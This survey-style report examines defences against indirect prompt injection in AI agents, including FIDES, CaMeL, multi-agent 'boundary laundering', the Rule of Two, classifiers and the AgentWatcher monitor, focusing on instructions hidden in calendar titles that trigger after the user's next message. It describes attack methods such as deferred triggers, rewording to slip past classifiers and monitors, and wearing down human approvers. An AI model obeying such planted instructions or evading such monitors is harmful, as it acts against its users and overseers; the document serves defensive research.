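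If an orchestrator's context has a single label, then once the orchestrator reads a stranger's title, every later tool call counts as derived from that title, including calls the user asked for. Provenance this coarse gives the same answers as the longer rule. A vendor can make the provenance finer by keeping some text out of the orchestrator's context. Software can also estimate how much each input influenced an output, but an estimate can be wrong, and vendors chose fixed rules partly to avoid that kind of error.

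In the scheduling example, by contrast, even the most detailed record of a single run would not be enough. Pandey and colleagues sort failures of authorisation into eight classes. In their model, a sufficiently informed monitor of single runs covers six classes exactly and a seventh with some false alarms. Only the scheduling class requires a comparison between runs. These counts depend on how they defined the classes, and they tested the monitors on small formal models. Still, the result suggests that premise 2 holds without qualification only for a fairly narrow group of failures. The window attack is not in that group, because the path from the stranger's title to the tool call lies within a single run.

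It is also unclear how often real agents leak information this way. Pandey and colleagues found no such leaks in 80 trials of Claude Sonnet 4.6, which puts the rate for the task they tested below about 3.7% with 95% confidence.

### Short memory and other failures

The failures in Gemini, ChatGPT and Copilot need different repairs, and only some of them call for a longer record:

| Failure | Type | Repair |
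|---|---|---|
| Gemini opened the window one turn after reading the title | Short memory | Keep the record for the whole session |
| ChatGPT acted on instructions saved in an earlier chat | Short memory | Store the source with each memory entry |
| ChatGPT could use Connectors after Memory | Missing case | Apply the rule in both orders |
| Copilot left later web requests unchecked | Missing case | Check every request |
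| Gemini treated a reply as consent to a question the user had not understood | Missing information | Ask in a display that the model cannot write to |
| An agent reads a document and emails its contents to a stranger | Missing information | Record where the instruction came from, or ask the user |
| An assistant's choice of meeting time depends on a confidential reason | Limit of any monitor that watches one run | Compare runs, or withhold the reason |

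A missing case is usually easy to fix once found, but the vendor can't be sure it was the last one. Hardy's list of protected files had the same weakness. The problem of short memory is easier to anticipate. A designer can work out how long a piece of text can influence the assistant and make the record last at least that long, without having to imagine each attack. The drawback is that users then get more refusals and questions.

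For the scheduling assistant, Pandey and colleagues suggest limiting what the agent can read. If the part that writes the proposal receives only the free and busy times, its choice cannot depend on why someone is busy. This requires an extra run of the agent, and the assistant can no longer use the details for legitimate purposes, such as leaving a longer gap after a difficult meeting.

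## Defences that follow untrusted text through the whole conversation

The session-long rule stops the deferred instruction, but it also makes the assistant refuse or question many actions the user wants. Several research groups have looked for ways to keep the session-long record while interfering with fewer of those actions. Most of their designs control which model reads the stranger's title.

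Marking copied words would not be enough to track a deferred instruction, which can determine which tool an agent later calls without leaving any of its words in the call. *Ghost in the Agent* (2026) points out that outside text can have this kind of influence, and that the effect may come several steps or sessions later.

### FIDES: labels on data

FIDES, a Microsoft design, uses taint tracking, which means that it marks data from untrusted sources and carries the mark to everything derived from that data. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, give each piece of data two labels. One records whether the data is trusted (T) or untrusted (U), and the other records who may read it. When software combines *x* and *y* to produce *z*, the result gets the label

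ℓ(*z*) = ℓ(*x*) ⊔ ℓ(*y*),

where ⊔, the "join", keeps the restrictions of both. Anything derived partly from untrusted data is untrusted, so T ⊔ U = U. If Ann, Bob and Carol may read one document, and Bob, Carol and Dan may read another, only Bob and Carol may read a summary of the two.

A policy engine outside the model checks the labels just before each tool call. One policy allows a consequential action only if both the decision to take it and the action's arguments are trusted. Another lets data out only if every recipient is allowed to read it.

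FIDES stores the stranger's title in a variable and shows the orchestrator only the variable's name, which the orchestrator can pass to another tool without seeing the text. If the orchestrator read the title, its whole context would become untrusted, and FIDES would allow and block the same actions as the session-long rule. If a model has to read the title, for instance to summarise the day, the orchestrator can give the job to a quarantined model, which has no tools and so cannot carry out the instruction to open the window.

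If the orchestrator needs the text itself, it can open the variable, but its context then becomes untrusted and stays untrusted after the user's next message. In FIDES's algorithm, the conversation's new label is the join of its old label and the new message's label, and joining untrusted (U) with trusted (T) gives U. The policy engine would therefore block the assistant from opening the window in the second turn.

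This protection depends on correct labels and policies. It also assumes that nobody has tampered with the model, the tool descriptions or the user's messages. The Copilot attack that began with a link would have broken the assumption about the user's messages, because the link put a stranger's text in the user's own message.

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 user tasks in four simulated settings and attacks planted in the data that the agent reads. With GPT-4o, they counted 152 successful attacks on a basic agent, 21 on FIDES with its policy checks switched off, and none with them on. The next table gives the percentage of tasks that each agent completed when there was no attack:

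| Agent | Office | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic agent, no checks | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 |
| Basic agent with labels and checks | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 |
| FIDES with checks | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 |

The middle row roughly measures the strict form of the session-long rule, which refuses instead of asking. Hiding text in variables recovered part of the loss everywhere except in travel, where the policies already allowed many tools in an untrusted context and GPT-4o had trouble using the variables. With o1, a stronger reasoning model, FIDES had an average task completion rate 16 percentage points higher than that of the basic agent with checks. The extra queries to the quarantined model add time and computation, which Costa and colleagues had not tried to reduce.

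Each AgentDojo task starts from one user request, so these results do not cover an instruction that waits for the user's next message. FIDES's algorithm implies that it would stop such an instruction.

### CaMeL: a plan made before the assistant reads anything

CaMeL, which Google DeepMind researchers and others presented in 2025, makes the important decision earlier. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) describes its two models. A privileged model sees the user's request and the tool descriptions, and writes a short Python program to do the job. A quarantined model processes outside text but cannot call tools. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. According to *CaMeLoT* (2026), the interpreter stores the quarantined model's results as tagged variables, tracks the tags, and applies the policies whenever the program calls a tool.

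For "What is on my calendar?", the program would fetch the events and return them. It contains no call to open a window, and the stranger's event title can't add one because the program is written before the title is read. Outside text can affect which branch runs, but only among branches the privileged model has already written.

When the user sends a second message, the privileged model has to write another program. If the developer gives it the whole conversation, including an answer that repeats an event's title, the deferred instruction in that title reaches the privileged model. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that when agents keep their history between calls, earlier outputs may derive from untrusted data, and they say such outputs should stay out of the later context. If the user then says "move the second one to Friday", the software would have to connect "the second one" to a stored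 event without showing the privileged model its title.

CaMeL also depends on its interpreter tracking every influence correctly. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, found two gaps. The first is that CaMeL raises a variable's label when the program assigns a new value to it, but if a secret causes the program to skip the assignment, the variable keeps its old label even though its value now reveals something about the secret. The second gap was in code outside the interpreter that retried failed programs. Each refusal can reveal one bit, and repeated attempts can reveal more. Garby and colleagues built an agent on a small programming language whose tracking they proved correct with a proof checker. The agent resisted attack in all but two of 1,296 runs on AgentDojo's banking tasks.

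How much CaMeL reduces task completion varies a great deal between tests. Aljumaily, Alseelawi and Alshabandar (2026), in *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component*, report that CaMeL completed 77% of AgentDojo's tasks in the original evaluation, against 84% for an undefended agent. Garby and colleagues found that switching on its policy checks halved the share of banking tasks it completed. In newly generated test cases, *The Devil is in the Context* (2026) reports that attacks succeeded 17.5% of the time without a defence and 2.5% with CaMeL, which completed only 27.5% of the tasks. PromptArmor, which filters content before the agent reads it, let through 7.5% of attacks and completed 90% of the tasks. These percentages are consistent with a set of 40 cases, in which one attack would have succeeded against CaMeL and three against PromptArmor, so they are better evidence about lost tasks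 than about which defence is more secure.

CaMeL is also slow. *ToolFence* (2026) attributes this to writing a program, running it under restrictions, rewriting it after errors and calling the quarantined model for untrusted outputs.

### When one agent briefs another

Assistants such as Gemini have several agents, and protecting each one separately leaves a gap between them. Peters-Gill and colleagues applied CaMeL to an orchestrator, a database agent and a notification agent. The user asked the system to send a colleague a summary of job applicants on Slack. One database entry contained an instruction to send the data elsewhere as well.

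The first two agents behaved correctly. The orchestrator never read the entry, and its program did not change. But the program inserted the summary into the sentence it sent to the notification agent. That agent treats whatever the orchestrator sends as its user's request, so its privileged model read the planted instruction as trusted text and added an email to the plan. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this "boundary laundering".

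The same thing could happen with the window. If the user asked to see today's meetings on a living room display, the orchestrator might copy the meeting titles into its request to the home agent, which can also open the window. A mark that is lost between agents has the same weakness as one lost between turns, because the text is passed on without any record that it is untrusted.

The fix, multi-CaMeL, splits each request into an instruction and a set of variables. The receiving agent's privileged model gets the instruction and the variables' names. The interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output. The variables keep their records of origin when they pass to another agent.

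Peters-Gill and colleagues tested this on a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, with 949 attacked task instances for each model and configuration. Averaged over five models, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with a separate CaMeL for each agent, and never with multi-CaMeL. Every attack that succeeded against the separate CaMeLs used boundary laundering. GPT-5.5 resisted all 949 attacks without any of these defences, so the benchmark cannot show whether they help that model. Peters-Gill and colleagues say stronger attacks might still succeed.

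On 112 tasks from a benchmark about industrial equipment, separate CaMeL agents had a completion rate 21.6 percentage points lower than undefended ones, and multi-CaMeL lost another 3.2 points. For the two strongest models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5, the losses were 13.4 and 0.85 points. Most failures occurred because the agent had to finalize its plan before it could see that it needed another step.

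### Six patterns and the Rule of Two

FIDES and CaMeL are complete designs, but a developer can use parts of them. Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, describe six patterns that follow one principle. Once an agent has taken in untrusted text, that text must have no way to trigger a consequential action. The table applies the patterns to the invitation:

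| Pattern | Treatment of the invitation | What the title could still affect |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model chooses from a fixed list of actions and never sees their results | Nothing the model does |
| Plan, then execute | The assistant fixes its tool calls before it reads the calendar | The contents of a planned call, such as the text of an email |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each invitation and returns a restricted value, such as yes or no | The value for that invitation |
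| Dual LLM | A model without tools reads the title, and the model with tools handles a placeholder | The text that replaces the placeholder |
| Code, then execute | The assistant writes a program first, as in CaMeL | Data that the program uses |
| Context minimisation | Software removes text that the assistant no longer needs | Anything the assistant does before the removal |

The first five stop the title from adding a call to open the window. The sixth removes text from the conversation, which Beurer-Kellner and colleagues illustrate by removing a user's own prompt. If software deleted the title and every copy of it at the end of the first turn, a restriction that ended then would no longer end too early. But the assistant would have to read the calendar again to answer a follow-up question about the meeting.

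Beurer-Kellner and colleagues compare designs through ten case studies, including an email and calendar assistant, but do not measure attack rates. They conclude that agents able to attempt any task are unlikely to offer reliable guarantees while they depend on current language models.

Meta's "Agents Rule of Two", from October 2025, is simpler because it does not track individual pieces of text. It allows an unsupervised agent to have at most two of three properties within one session: it processes untrusted inputs, it has access to sensitive systems or private data, and it can change something or communicate externally. If a task needs all three, a person or some other reliable check has to approve the agent's actions, or the agent has to restart with a fresh context.

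An assistant that reads invitations, has access to the user's calendar and operates a window has all three properties, so it would need supervision in the second turn as well as the first. The developer largely decides this in advance by choosing the agent's tools. Applying the rule therefore requires an accurate list of what each tool can read and do, but no record of how text moves through the model. Its weak point is that a developer can misclassify a tool. If the developer did not count the window as a sensitive system, an agent that read strangers' messages and controlled only the window would have just two of the properties and could operate unsupervised.

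### Chrome's limits on sites

Google has built a restriction of this broader kind into its Chrome browser, which has an agent that can use websites for the user. According to 9to5Google's *Google explains Gemini in Chrome’s agentic browsing security, protections*, "Agent Origin Sets" limit the agent to data from origins (roughly, websites) that are related to the task, plus data that the user has chosen to share.

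Suppose the user asks the agent to compare hotels, and a review contains an instruction to open a window in the user's home through their smart-home site. That site has nothing to do with hotels, so the agent cannot reach it now or later in the task. The browser does not have to detect the instruction or track when it arrived, but the protection depends on how well Google's software identifies relevant sites.

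Limits between sites do not separate actions within one site, so an agent working in webmail can read strangers' messages and send replies at the same origin. Chrome has other checks for such cases, including the alignment critic and asking the user to confirm before the agent makes a purchase or sends a message. Chrome also asks before the agent visits a banking or medical site on a fixed list or signs in with a saved password.

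### CheckTool: does the text trigger a call now?

CheckTool, from *Defense Against Indirect Prompt Injection via Tool Result Parsing* (Yu, Cheng and Liu, 2026), tests outside text directly, without a label or a plan. Before the agent sees a tool's output, CheckTool gives it to a language model and checks whether the model tries to call another tool. If it does not, CheckTool treats the text as safe and passes it to the agent. If it does, the software can reject the text or ask the model to remove the part that prompted the call.

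Against the strongest attack Yu and colleagues tried, CheckTool reduced the attack's success rate on the model gpt-oss-120b from 26.45% to 2.42%. Without an attack, the share of tasks completed fell from 61.86% to 53.61%. With Qwen3-32b, that share fell much more, from 83.51% to 42.27%, because the check often wrongly flagged ordinary data as a trigger and removed information the agent needed.

An instruction that waits for the user's next message would probably pass CheckTool. That message has not arrived when the check runs, so a model that follows the instruction exactly makes no tool call, and CheckTool returns the text as safe. This is an inference, because Yu and colleagues tested three standard attacks, none of which had a delayed trigger. CheckTool might still catch the instruction if the model acts on it too early.

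The software runs the check when a tool returns its result, so it would not examine that text again when the user replies. It keeps its record for even less time than a turn-scoped rule does. Simulating a next message during the check might expose the simplest deferred instructions, but the software would have to guess which event would trigger a conditional one.

Yu and colleagues also combine CheckTool with a parser that extracts only the data the agent needs, in the format it expects. Against the strongest attack, the combinations kept the success rate at or below 0.53% on all three models tested. Such a parser might remove an instruction from a field for dates or email addresses, whether the instruction is meant to take effect immediately or later. An event title is free text, so the expected format helps the parser less there.

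### The price of a mark that lasts

A hypothetical session of 20 turns shows how a session-long mark burdens the user. The assistant reads one email, in turn 2. The user then asks for six sensitive actions unrelated to the email, in turns 5, 8, 11, 14, 17 and 20.

| Rule | Turns in which the restriction applies | Questions to the user | A seventh action, which the email prompted later |
|---|---|---|---|
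| Turn-scoped | 1 | 0 | Goes ahead |
| Session-long | 19 | 6 | Waits for the user's answer |
| Session-long, but the user vouches for the email in turn 2 | 0 | 1 | Goes ahead if the user overlooked the instruction |
| Email stays in a variable that the orchestrator never opens | 0 | 0 | Does not occur, because the orchestrator never reads the instruction |

Under the session-long rule, the assistant asks about all six wanted actions, just as it would under a rule that made it ask every time. If it had read the same email in turn 15 instead, it would have asked only two questions.

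A user with two such sessions a day would answer 60 questions in a five-day week. If one email in 10,000 contained an injection, the user would approve about 60,000 harmless actions for each session in which a question mattered. Both figures are illustrative, but the imbalance helps explain why people stop reading approval requests.

In tests, agents needed fewer approvals than in this example, because they do not always read outside text before they act. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, counted the approvals an agent needed across all the AgentDojo tasks it completed. With the model o3-mini, an agent that asked before every consequential action needed 48.2 approvals on average. One that asked only when its context or data was labelled untrusted needed 32.4, and FIDES needed 18.8.

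Kolluri and colleagues then built PRUDENTIA, which tells the agent which labels and policies apply so that it can plan around them. PRUDENTIA completed 59.1% of the tasks without any approval, compared with 24.3% for the agent that always asked. With another model, o4-mini, it needed 19.2 approvals compared with 36.8 for FIDES, though FIDES completed slightly more tasks (75.7% against 73.2%). The counts assume that people approve every action in a successful run and stop every attack, so they measure how often people are interrupted, not how well they judge the requests.

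Aljumaily and colleagues studied how marks and approvals work alongside a fixed policy. The strictest of the four monitors in their study allowed only the actions that the user's task required and restricted where confidential data could go. It would block the assistant from opening the window in either turn, because the user never asks for that.

They ran 156 attacks per defence on each of two small open models. Behind the strictest monitor, the models proposed the attacker's action in 64% and 84% of attacks, but the monitor let through only 1.3% and 7.7%. The attacks that got through put false information in a report the user had asked for. The larger model completed 99% of ordinary tasks both with and without the monitor. A poorly coded monitor could lose much of this benefit. Of 33 variants of the attacks, a monitor with simple checks on arguments would have let through 18, one with more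 careful checks 6, and the strictest 1.

Aljumaily and colleagues studied approvals and marks only in simulation, with assumed rates of human error. A reviewer behind the strictest monitor checked severe actions, and milder ones too once the session had taken in untrusted content. This added check reduced the remaining harm from 0.69 to 0.26 on a scale of 10, and raised the number of questions per ordinary task from 0.31 to 0.57. With no monitor, a fully compromised model could keep asking until the tired reviewer made a mistake, and it carried out a severe action in every simulated episode. Limiting it to one question per episode reduced that to 17.3% of episodes. The exact figures depend on the assumptions, but a reviewer with any fixed chance of error will eventually approve something harmful if the requests never stop.

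### Clearing a mark

A session-long mark is less of a burden if the software can remove it safely. To do that, the software needs evidence that the untrusted text is gone, that someone has checked it, or that its remaining influence is small.

Garby and colleagues' language can "fork" a conversation. The assistant reads the calendar in a temporary copy, returns a result and discards the copy. Only the result enters the main conversation, and it keeps its label. A separate command clears a conversation entirely. Either method fails if the calendar title remains somewhere without a label, such as in a summary or long-term memory.

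The user can also vouch for the text. Kolluri and colleagues give the example of an email listing ten tasks, each of which requires a consequential action. If the user endorses the email, the software relabels it as trusted and the agent can do all ten tasks after one question instead of ten. But endorsing an email is riskier than approving one action, because it covers everything the model might take from the text, including any part the user did not notice. The endorsement screen would have to show the whole text as the model receives it. PRUDENTIA's software decides when to ask, so an injection cannot skip the question, but Kolluri and colleagues leave the screen's design to future work.

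Costa and colleagues mention that a system could relabel a document as trusted after a classifier finds no injection in it. They caution that this can weaken the guarantee. An instruction that the classifier missed would then be trusted as much as the user's own words.

A mark should also stay on text that the assistant saves for another session. *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (2026) tests a monitor that marks each value with its origin and keeps the mark in place as the agent works. Across eight models and 128 episodes per defence, agents without protection acted on a poisoned value in 61.7% of episodes, and agents with the monitor never did. The study calls its tests "multi-turn", but each turn is one tool call by the agent, so the tests do not measure what happens after the user sends a new message.

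### When the text should decide

The remaining difficulty is that users sometimes want outside text to determine what the assistant does. Costa and colleagues identified the AgentDojo tasks in which the right sequence of actions depends on what the agent reads. These made up 5% of the office tasks and 10% of the travel tasks, but 43.8% of the banking tasks and 42.9% of the Slack tasks. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues think an email and calendar assistant would rarely need to work this way, which fits the low figure for office tasks. The same would not be true of an assistant that pays bills, since many of the banking tasks require the agent to open a file and follow the instructions in it. FIDES blocks most of those tasks, as its policies are designed to do.

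For some of these tasks, the orchestrator needs only a very short answer. Suppose the user says, "If anyone has emailed to ask for a meeting, put it in my calendar." FIDES can handle this in four steps:

1. The quarantined model reads the emails and answers yes or no to whether one of them requests a meeting.
2. The orchestrator sees only that answer. The policy accepts it because one bit cannot contain an instruction.
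3. If the answer is yes, the quarantined model extracts the date, time and participants into a variable.
4. The orchestrator creates the event from the variable without reading it.

The sender of an email can still cause a false "yes" or put wrong details in the event. The email cannot make the assistant open a window, because the orchestrator never receives an instruction to do so. The answer can also be a choice from a fixed list, such as scheduling a meeting or forwarding the email. The sender can then influence only which item the assistant chooses.

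These limits weaken if the orchestrator sends many queries about the same text. Twenty yes-or-no answers, for example, have 2²⁰, or more than a million, possible combinations. A vendor would have to limit the total information across all answers as well as the size of each one.

Short answers also do not help when a user says, "Get the house ready the way the invitation describes." The user has asked the assistant to follow the stranger's text, so a record of where the request came from cannot be used to separate wanted actions from unwanted ones. The vendor can still require the user to approve each action, or allow invitations to trigger only harmless actions, such as turning on the lights, and exclude control of the window.

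## Trained detectors, tests with delayed triggers, and attacks seen in use

If the user has asked the assistant to get the house ready as an invitation describes, a record of where each request came from does not help detect an attack, but the wording of the invitation might. Turning on the lights is a normal way to prepare for guests, but opening a bedroom window while nobody is home is not. A fixed rule can act on that difference only if someone anticipated it. A trained model can often recognise it even if nobody did, though it will sometimes be wrong.

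Vendors train classifiers to score incoming text for signs of an injection, and software filters out or flags text that scores above a threshold. They also give the assistant's own language model extra training, called model hardening, so that it keeps to the user's request when outside text contains instructions.

### What a classifier can catch

A turn-scoped rule depends on when the tool call comes, but a classifier can examine the stranger's meeting title as soon as the calendar agent returns it. The title already contains the deferred instruction, and it has to mention the window even if the window opens later. The timing condition may make detection easier, since few real meeting titles include instructions for what to do after the next message.

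Suppose the classifier flags a deferred instruction with probability *d*, and the model follows an unflagged one with probability *m*. Once the user has sent another message, the turn-scoped rule no longer applies, and the attack succeeds with probability

(1 − *d*) × *m*.

If *d* is 0.9 and *m* is 0.05, this is 0.5%, or one attempt in 200. The length of the delay matters only if it changes how likely the model is to comply.

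These probabilities are averages over a collection of attacks, but attackers don't choose from it at random. An attacker can use their own account to test rewordings of an instruction until one gets past both the classifier and the model. That version's chance of success may be far above 0.5%. The session-long rule does not have this weakness, because it stops the call or requires confirmation however the stranger worded the title.

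Classifiers also flag harmless text. Suppose again that one email in 10,000 contains an injection, and a classifier catches 99% of injections and wrongly flags 1% of other emails. In a million emails, it would flag 99 of the 100 injections and 9,999 harmless messages, so about one flagged email in a hundred would be an attack. The vendor can raise the threshold to reduce false alarms, but more injections will get through.

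In tests, some detectors have made agents much worse at ordinary work. In *AgentWatcher*, Wang, Zou and colleagues (2026) compared several detectors on AgentDojo, the benchmark that Costa and colleagues used for FIDES. PromptGuard reduced the attack success rate from 22% to 13%, but it also reduced the share of ordinary tasks completed from 73% to 40%. On WASP, a benchmark for agents that use websites, PIGuard reduced the share of correct actions from 99% to 8%.

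On another benchmark, Wang and colleagues' detector wrongly flagged an email in which an acquaintance asked the user to buy a light bulb and supplied a password to pay for it. The request was harmless in that test, but it was unrelated to the user's task and involved money and someone else's account. Wang and colleagues conclude that such cases can be inherently hard to classify without knowing how much to trust the sender.

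### How Google finds attacks and retrains

A classifier trained on last year's attacks may not recognise this year's, so vendors keep updating their training data. Gavish described Google's process for Workspace in April 2026:

1. Google collects new attacks from its own human testers, from automated testing, from outside researchers whom it pays for reports, and from public disclosures.
2. Staff reproduce each attack, check whether it duplicates a known one, classify it by technique and impact, and assign it to a team.
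3. A system called Simula generates variants of the attack.
4. Google retrains its classifiers on some of the variants and tests them on others. It also uses the data to revise the instructions for its model-based defences and to harden Gemini.
5. Google simulates attacks on applications such as Gmail and Docs, with and without the changed defence, and compares the results.

Gavish reports that the faster process increased the generation of synthetic data by 75%, and that hardening made attacks succeed less often without making Gemini less efficient in normal use. Gavish gives no success rates, so outsiders cannot judge how large the improvement was.

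Testing the classifier on unseen variants guards against simple memorisation. But those variants come from the same known attacks as the training data, so a good result does not show that the classifier would recognise a new technique. The collection of public disclosures should at least include the deferred attacks that Rehberger and SafeBreach published, since Google reproduces such reports internally.

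*Advancing Gemini's security safeguards* (2025) describes how Google DeepMind hardened Gemini against injected instructions. An automated system attacked Gemini in realistic scenarios and produced injections that worked, mostly attempts to obtain sensitive information. Google DeepMind then trained Gemini on these scenarios to ignore the injected instruction and answer the user's original request.

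This kind of training could leave a gap for deferred instructions. When the user asks about the calendar, the correct response is a list of events. A model that will ignore the stranger's event title gives that list, and so does a model that will open the window after the user's next message. If the training example ends there, both models get the same reward. To teach the difference, the example has to continue until the trigger arrives, and the reward has to depend on what the model does then. Google doesn't mention such examples in either of its accounts.

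### Attacks designed around the defence

In an adaptive attack, the attacker uses knowledge of a defence to try to defeat it. In 2025, such attacks showed how misleading ordinary tests could be.

Google DeepMind tried six defences before it turned to hardening. Three changed the text the model receives, for instance by marking off the untrusted part (spotlighting). The other three checked inputs or outputs, for instance by asking the model to review its own behaviour. Several of the six greatly reduced the success of fixed attacks. Spotlighting and self-review became much less effective once the automated attacker could adjust to them, and Google DeepMind concluded that testing only with fixed attacks gives "a false sense of security".

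*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, a white paper by Shi, Lin and colleagues (2025), contains the full results. Adaptive attacks did better than non-adaptive ones in 16 of 24 cases against the defences for Gemini 2.0.

In *The Attacker Moves Second* (October 2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues extended the point to 12 defences published by other developers against prompt injection and jailbreaks, which are attempts by users to get a model to break its own rules. Attack success rates had originally been reported as near zero for most of the 12, but adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them.

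Vendors have since replaced the models in these tests. The results still help in interpreting newer figures, because they show that the success rate depends on how hard the tester tried.

Hardening is supposed to teach models, among other things, to give a tool's output less authority than a user's message, but a 2026 experiment found a weakness here. In *Evaluating using Mock Tool Calls to Quarantine Untrusted Prompt Inputs*, Gros and Gleave (2026) asked seven models to judge other models' answers, some of which contained text meant to manipulate the verdict. They expected the models to resist better when the software presented the answer as a tool result. With that presentation, the manipulation worked more often in 29 of 60 comparisons and less often in only one. The other 30 showed no clear difference.

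When GPT-5.4 graded mathematics answers, manipulation succeeded 28% of the time if everything was in the user's message and 60% if the answer came as a tool result. Gros and Gleave suggest that models may learn during training to treat tools as a source of truth. The experiment tested verdicts, not actions such as opening a window, and none of the manipulations waited for a later message. But it supports Ye and colleagues' finding that correct labels do not reliably control how a model treats text.

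### Injection results for the models of 2026

Anthropic publishes injection results in its models' system cards, or safety reports. VentureBeat reported the February 2026 figures for Claude Opus 4.6, Digital Applied (2026) reported the June figures for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and The Decoder reported the July figures for Claude Opus 5. Gray Swan, named in the table, is a security company that runs injection tests.

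| Model | Test | Attacks that succeeded | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | Coding, 200 attempts | 0% | VentureBeat |
| Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, one attempt, no safeguards | 17.8% | VentureBeat |
| Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, by the 200th attempt | 78.6% without safeguards, 57.1% with them | VentureBeat |
| Opus 4.8 | Coding, adaptive attacks, 200 attempts per scenario | 2.09% | Digital Applied |
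| Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | The same coding test | 0.41% | Digital Applied |
| Opus 4.8 | Gray Swan's test, after 15 attempts | 5.5% | The Decoder |
| Opus 5 | Gray Swan's test, after 15 attempts | 2.0% | The Decoder |
| Opus 5 | 129 browser scenarios | 0% | The Decoder |

Within each test, the newer models did better. Comparisons between tests are less reliable. For instance, Opus 4.8 has a higher rate for coding than the older Opus 4.6, but the two figures may come from tests of different difficulty.

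The results for Opus 4.6 depended heavily on the setting and the number of attempts. In the graphical interface, about one attempt in six succeeded. If every attempt had the same independent chance, at least one of ten would have succeeded 86% of the time, and at least one of 200 almost always. The measured figure after 200 was 78.6%, so attacks must have been much less likely to succeed in some scenarios than in others. The two later percentages match 11 and 8 successes out of 14, which suggests that this test may have had only 14 scenarios.

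The true success rate could be above zero even though no attack succeeded in the 129 browser scenarios. If the scenarios were a random sample of the attacks people might try, the true rate would be below about 2.3% with 95% confidence. But somebody chose them, so the rate for a new technique could be higher.

The Decoder's figures come from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5. In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 described Mythos 5.1 as the company's most robust model so far on an external benchmark for indirect injection, but also reported that it accepted claims of authorisation it could not verify somewhat more readily than Opus 5 did. That second result comes from a general audit of the model's behaviour, not an injection test, but it is relevant here because Yair used false signs of permission to get Gemini to open the window. A model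 can therefore improve on an injection benchmark and still be weak at a related task.

Anthropic has since replaced these models with Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, which Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, reviewed in November.

OpenAI's results also vary with how the attack reaches the model. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 rarely failed when the attack came directly through the chat, but failed more often when it came through tools and outside content. An attack placed in an invitation title also reaches the model through tools and outside content.

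### AgentWatcher: from the action back to the text

Most classifiers examine text when it arrives. AgentWatcher, the detector by Wang and colleagues, starts from the action the agent is about to take and looks for the text that led to it.

It does this with attention weights, which are numbers inside a language model that indicate how strongly each token draws on each earlier one. Let *a*(*i*, *j*) be the weight between token *i* of the context and token *j* of the proposed action, averaged over the model's layers and over the parallel units, called heads, in each layer. For an action of *n* tokens, the importance of token *i* is

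*A*(*i*) = [*a*(*i*, 1) + *a*(*i*, 2) + … + *a*(*i*, *n*)] / *n*.

Single tokens give noisy results, so the software averages *A* over windows of ten tokens and picks the window with the highest average. It adds the 150 tokens before the window and the 50 after it, then repeats this until it has three separate passages. A second model, the monitor, reads these passages (at most 630 tokens in total) along with the user's task, the proposed action and a list of plain-language rules for what counts as an injection.

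Unlike the fixed checks in a policy engine, these rules depend on the monitor's judgment, which can be wrong. But they can cover attacks that fixed checks on data would allow. Wang and colleagues give the example of an agent that emails the right person but adds a phishing advertisement to the text. A policy on recipients would allow this email because every recipient is permitted.

On AgentDojo with GPT-4o-mini, AgentWatcher reduced successful attacks from 22% to at most 1%, while the share of tasks completed fell only from 73% to 71%. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, it reduced successful attacks from 46–48% to 1%.

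Wang and colleagues also tried adaptive attacks on a set of programming tasks. Some added text addressed to the monitor. Others used a language model to revise the injection repeatedly until it worked on both the agent and the monitor. Between 3% and 9% of these attacks succeeded, compared with 21% to 60% without a defence. This is a good result by 2025 standards, but it comes from the defence's developers, and a more determined attacker might do better.

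AgentWatcher has no record that resets when the user sends a message. When the orchestrator proposes to open the window in the second turn, AgentWatcher can search the whole context, including the title from the first turn. In principle, it could catch a deferred instruction that an arrival-time classifier missed. Wang and colleagues did not report testing this, and three of their design choices could weaken the protection.

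The first is a suggestion for saving time. Each check takes about eight seconds, so Wang and colleagues say that in long runs users may limit the search to a fixed number of the most recent outside texts. If the limit is five, and the user asks about the calendar and then has the assistant read six emails, the monitor no longer considers the stranger's title, but the orchestrator still has it. The monitor would then have the same gap as the turn-scoped rule, although its record would go back somewhat further.

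Wang and colleagues also recommend running the monitor only for actions listed as risky. Someone then has to remember to put the window on the list, just as Tymshare's staff would have had to list each protected file.

The third choice concerns the monitor's rules. Under one rule, meant to avoid false alarms, the monitor treats content as harmless if it comes from the source the user named. If the user asks for an email from Alice, for example, instructions in that email do not count as an injection. But a user who asks what is on the calendar has named the calendar as the source, and the calendar contains the stranger's event title. A monitor that applied the rule literally might let the instruction in that title through.

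### Benchmarks that end before the trigger

All these success rates depend on when the test ends. An AgentDojo task ends when the agent finishes the user's one request, so an instruction that depends on the next message is never triggered. The benchmark would record the attack as a failure and the model as safe, even if the model would have followed the instruction once that message arrived.

Other tests that Wang and colleagues used stop even earlier. InjecAgent gives the agent one user request and a tool result containing an injection, then checks whether the agent carries out the attacker's task. For WASP, they scored only the model's output at the step where the injected text first appeared. Their long-document tests check whether a detector can find an instruction among thousands of words, but they require a single answer and don't add a second user message.

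The rates in the table of Claude results are for particular settings and numbers of attempts, and none of them isolates instructions that wait.

A suitable test would use pairs of conversations with the same model, tools and target action. The injected instruction would apply at once in one conversation and after the user's next message in the other. The tester would continue both conversations past that message and count the action whenever it occurred. A third version with no injection would show how often the assistant took the action anyway. Running the pairs with and without a turn-scoped rule would separate the rule's effect from the model's own resistance.

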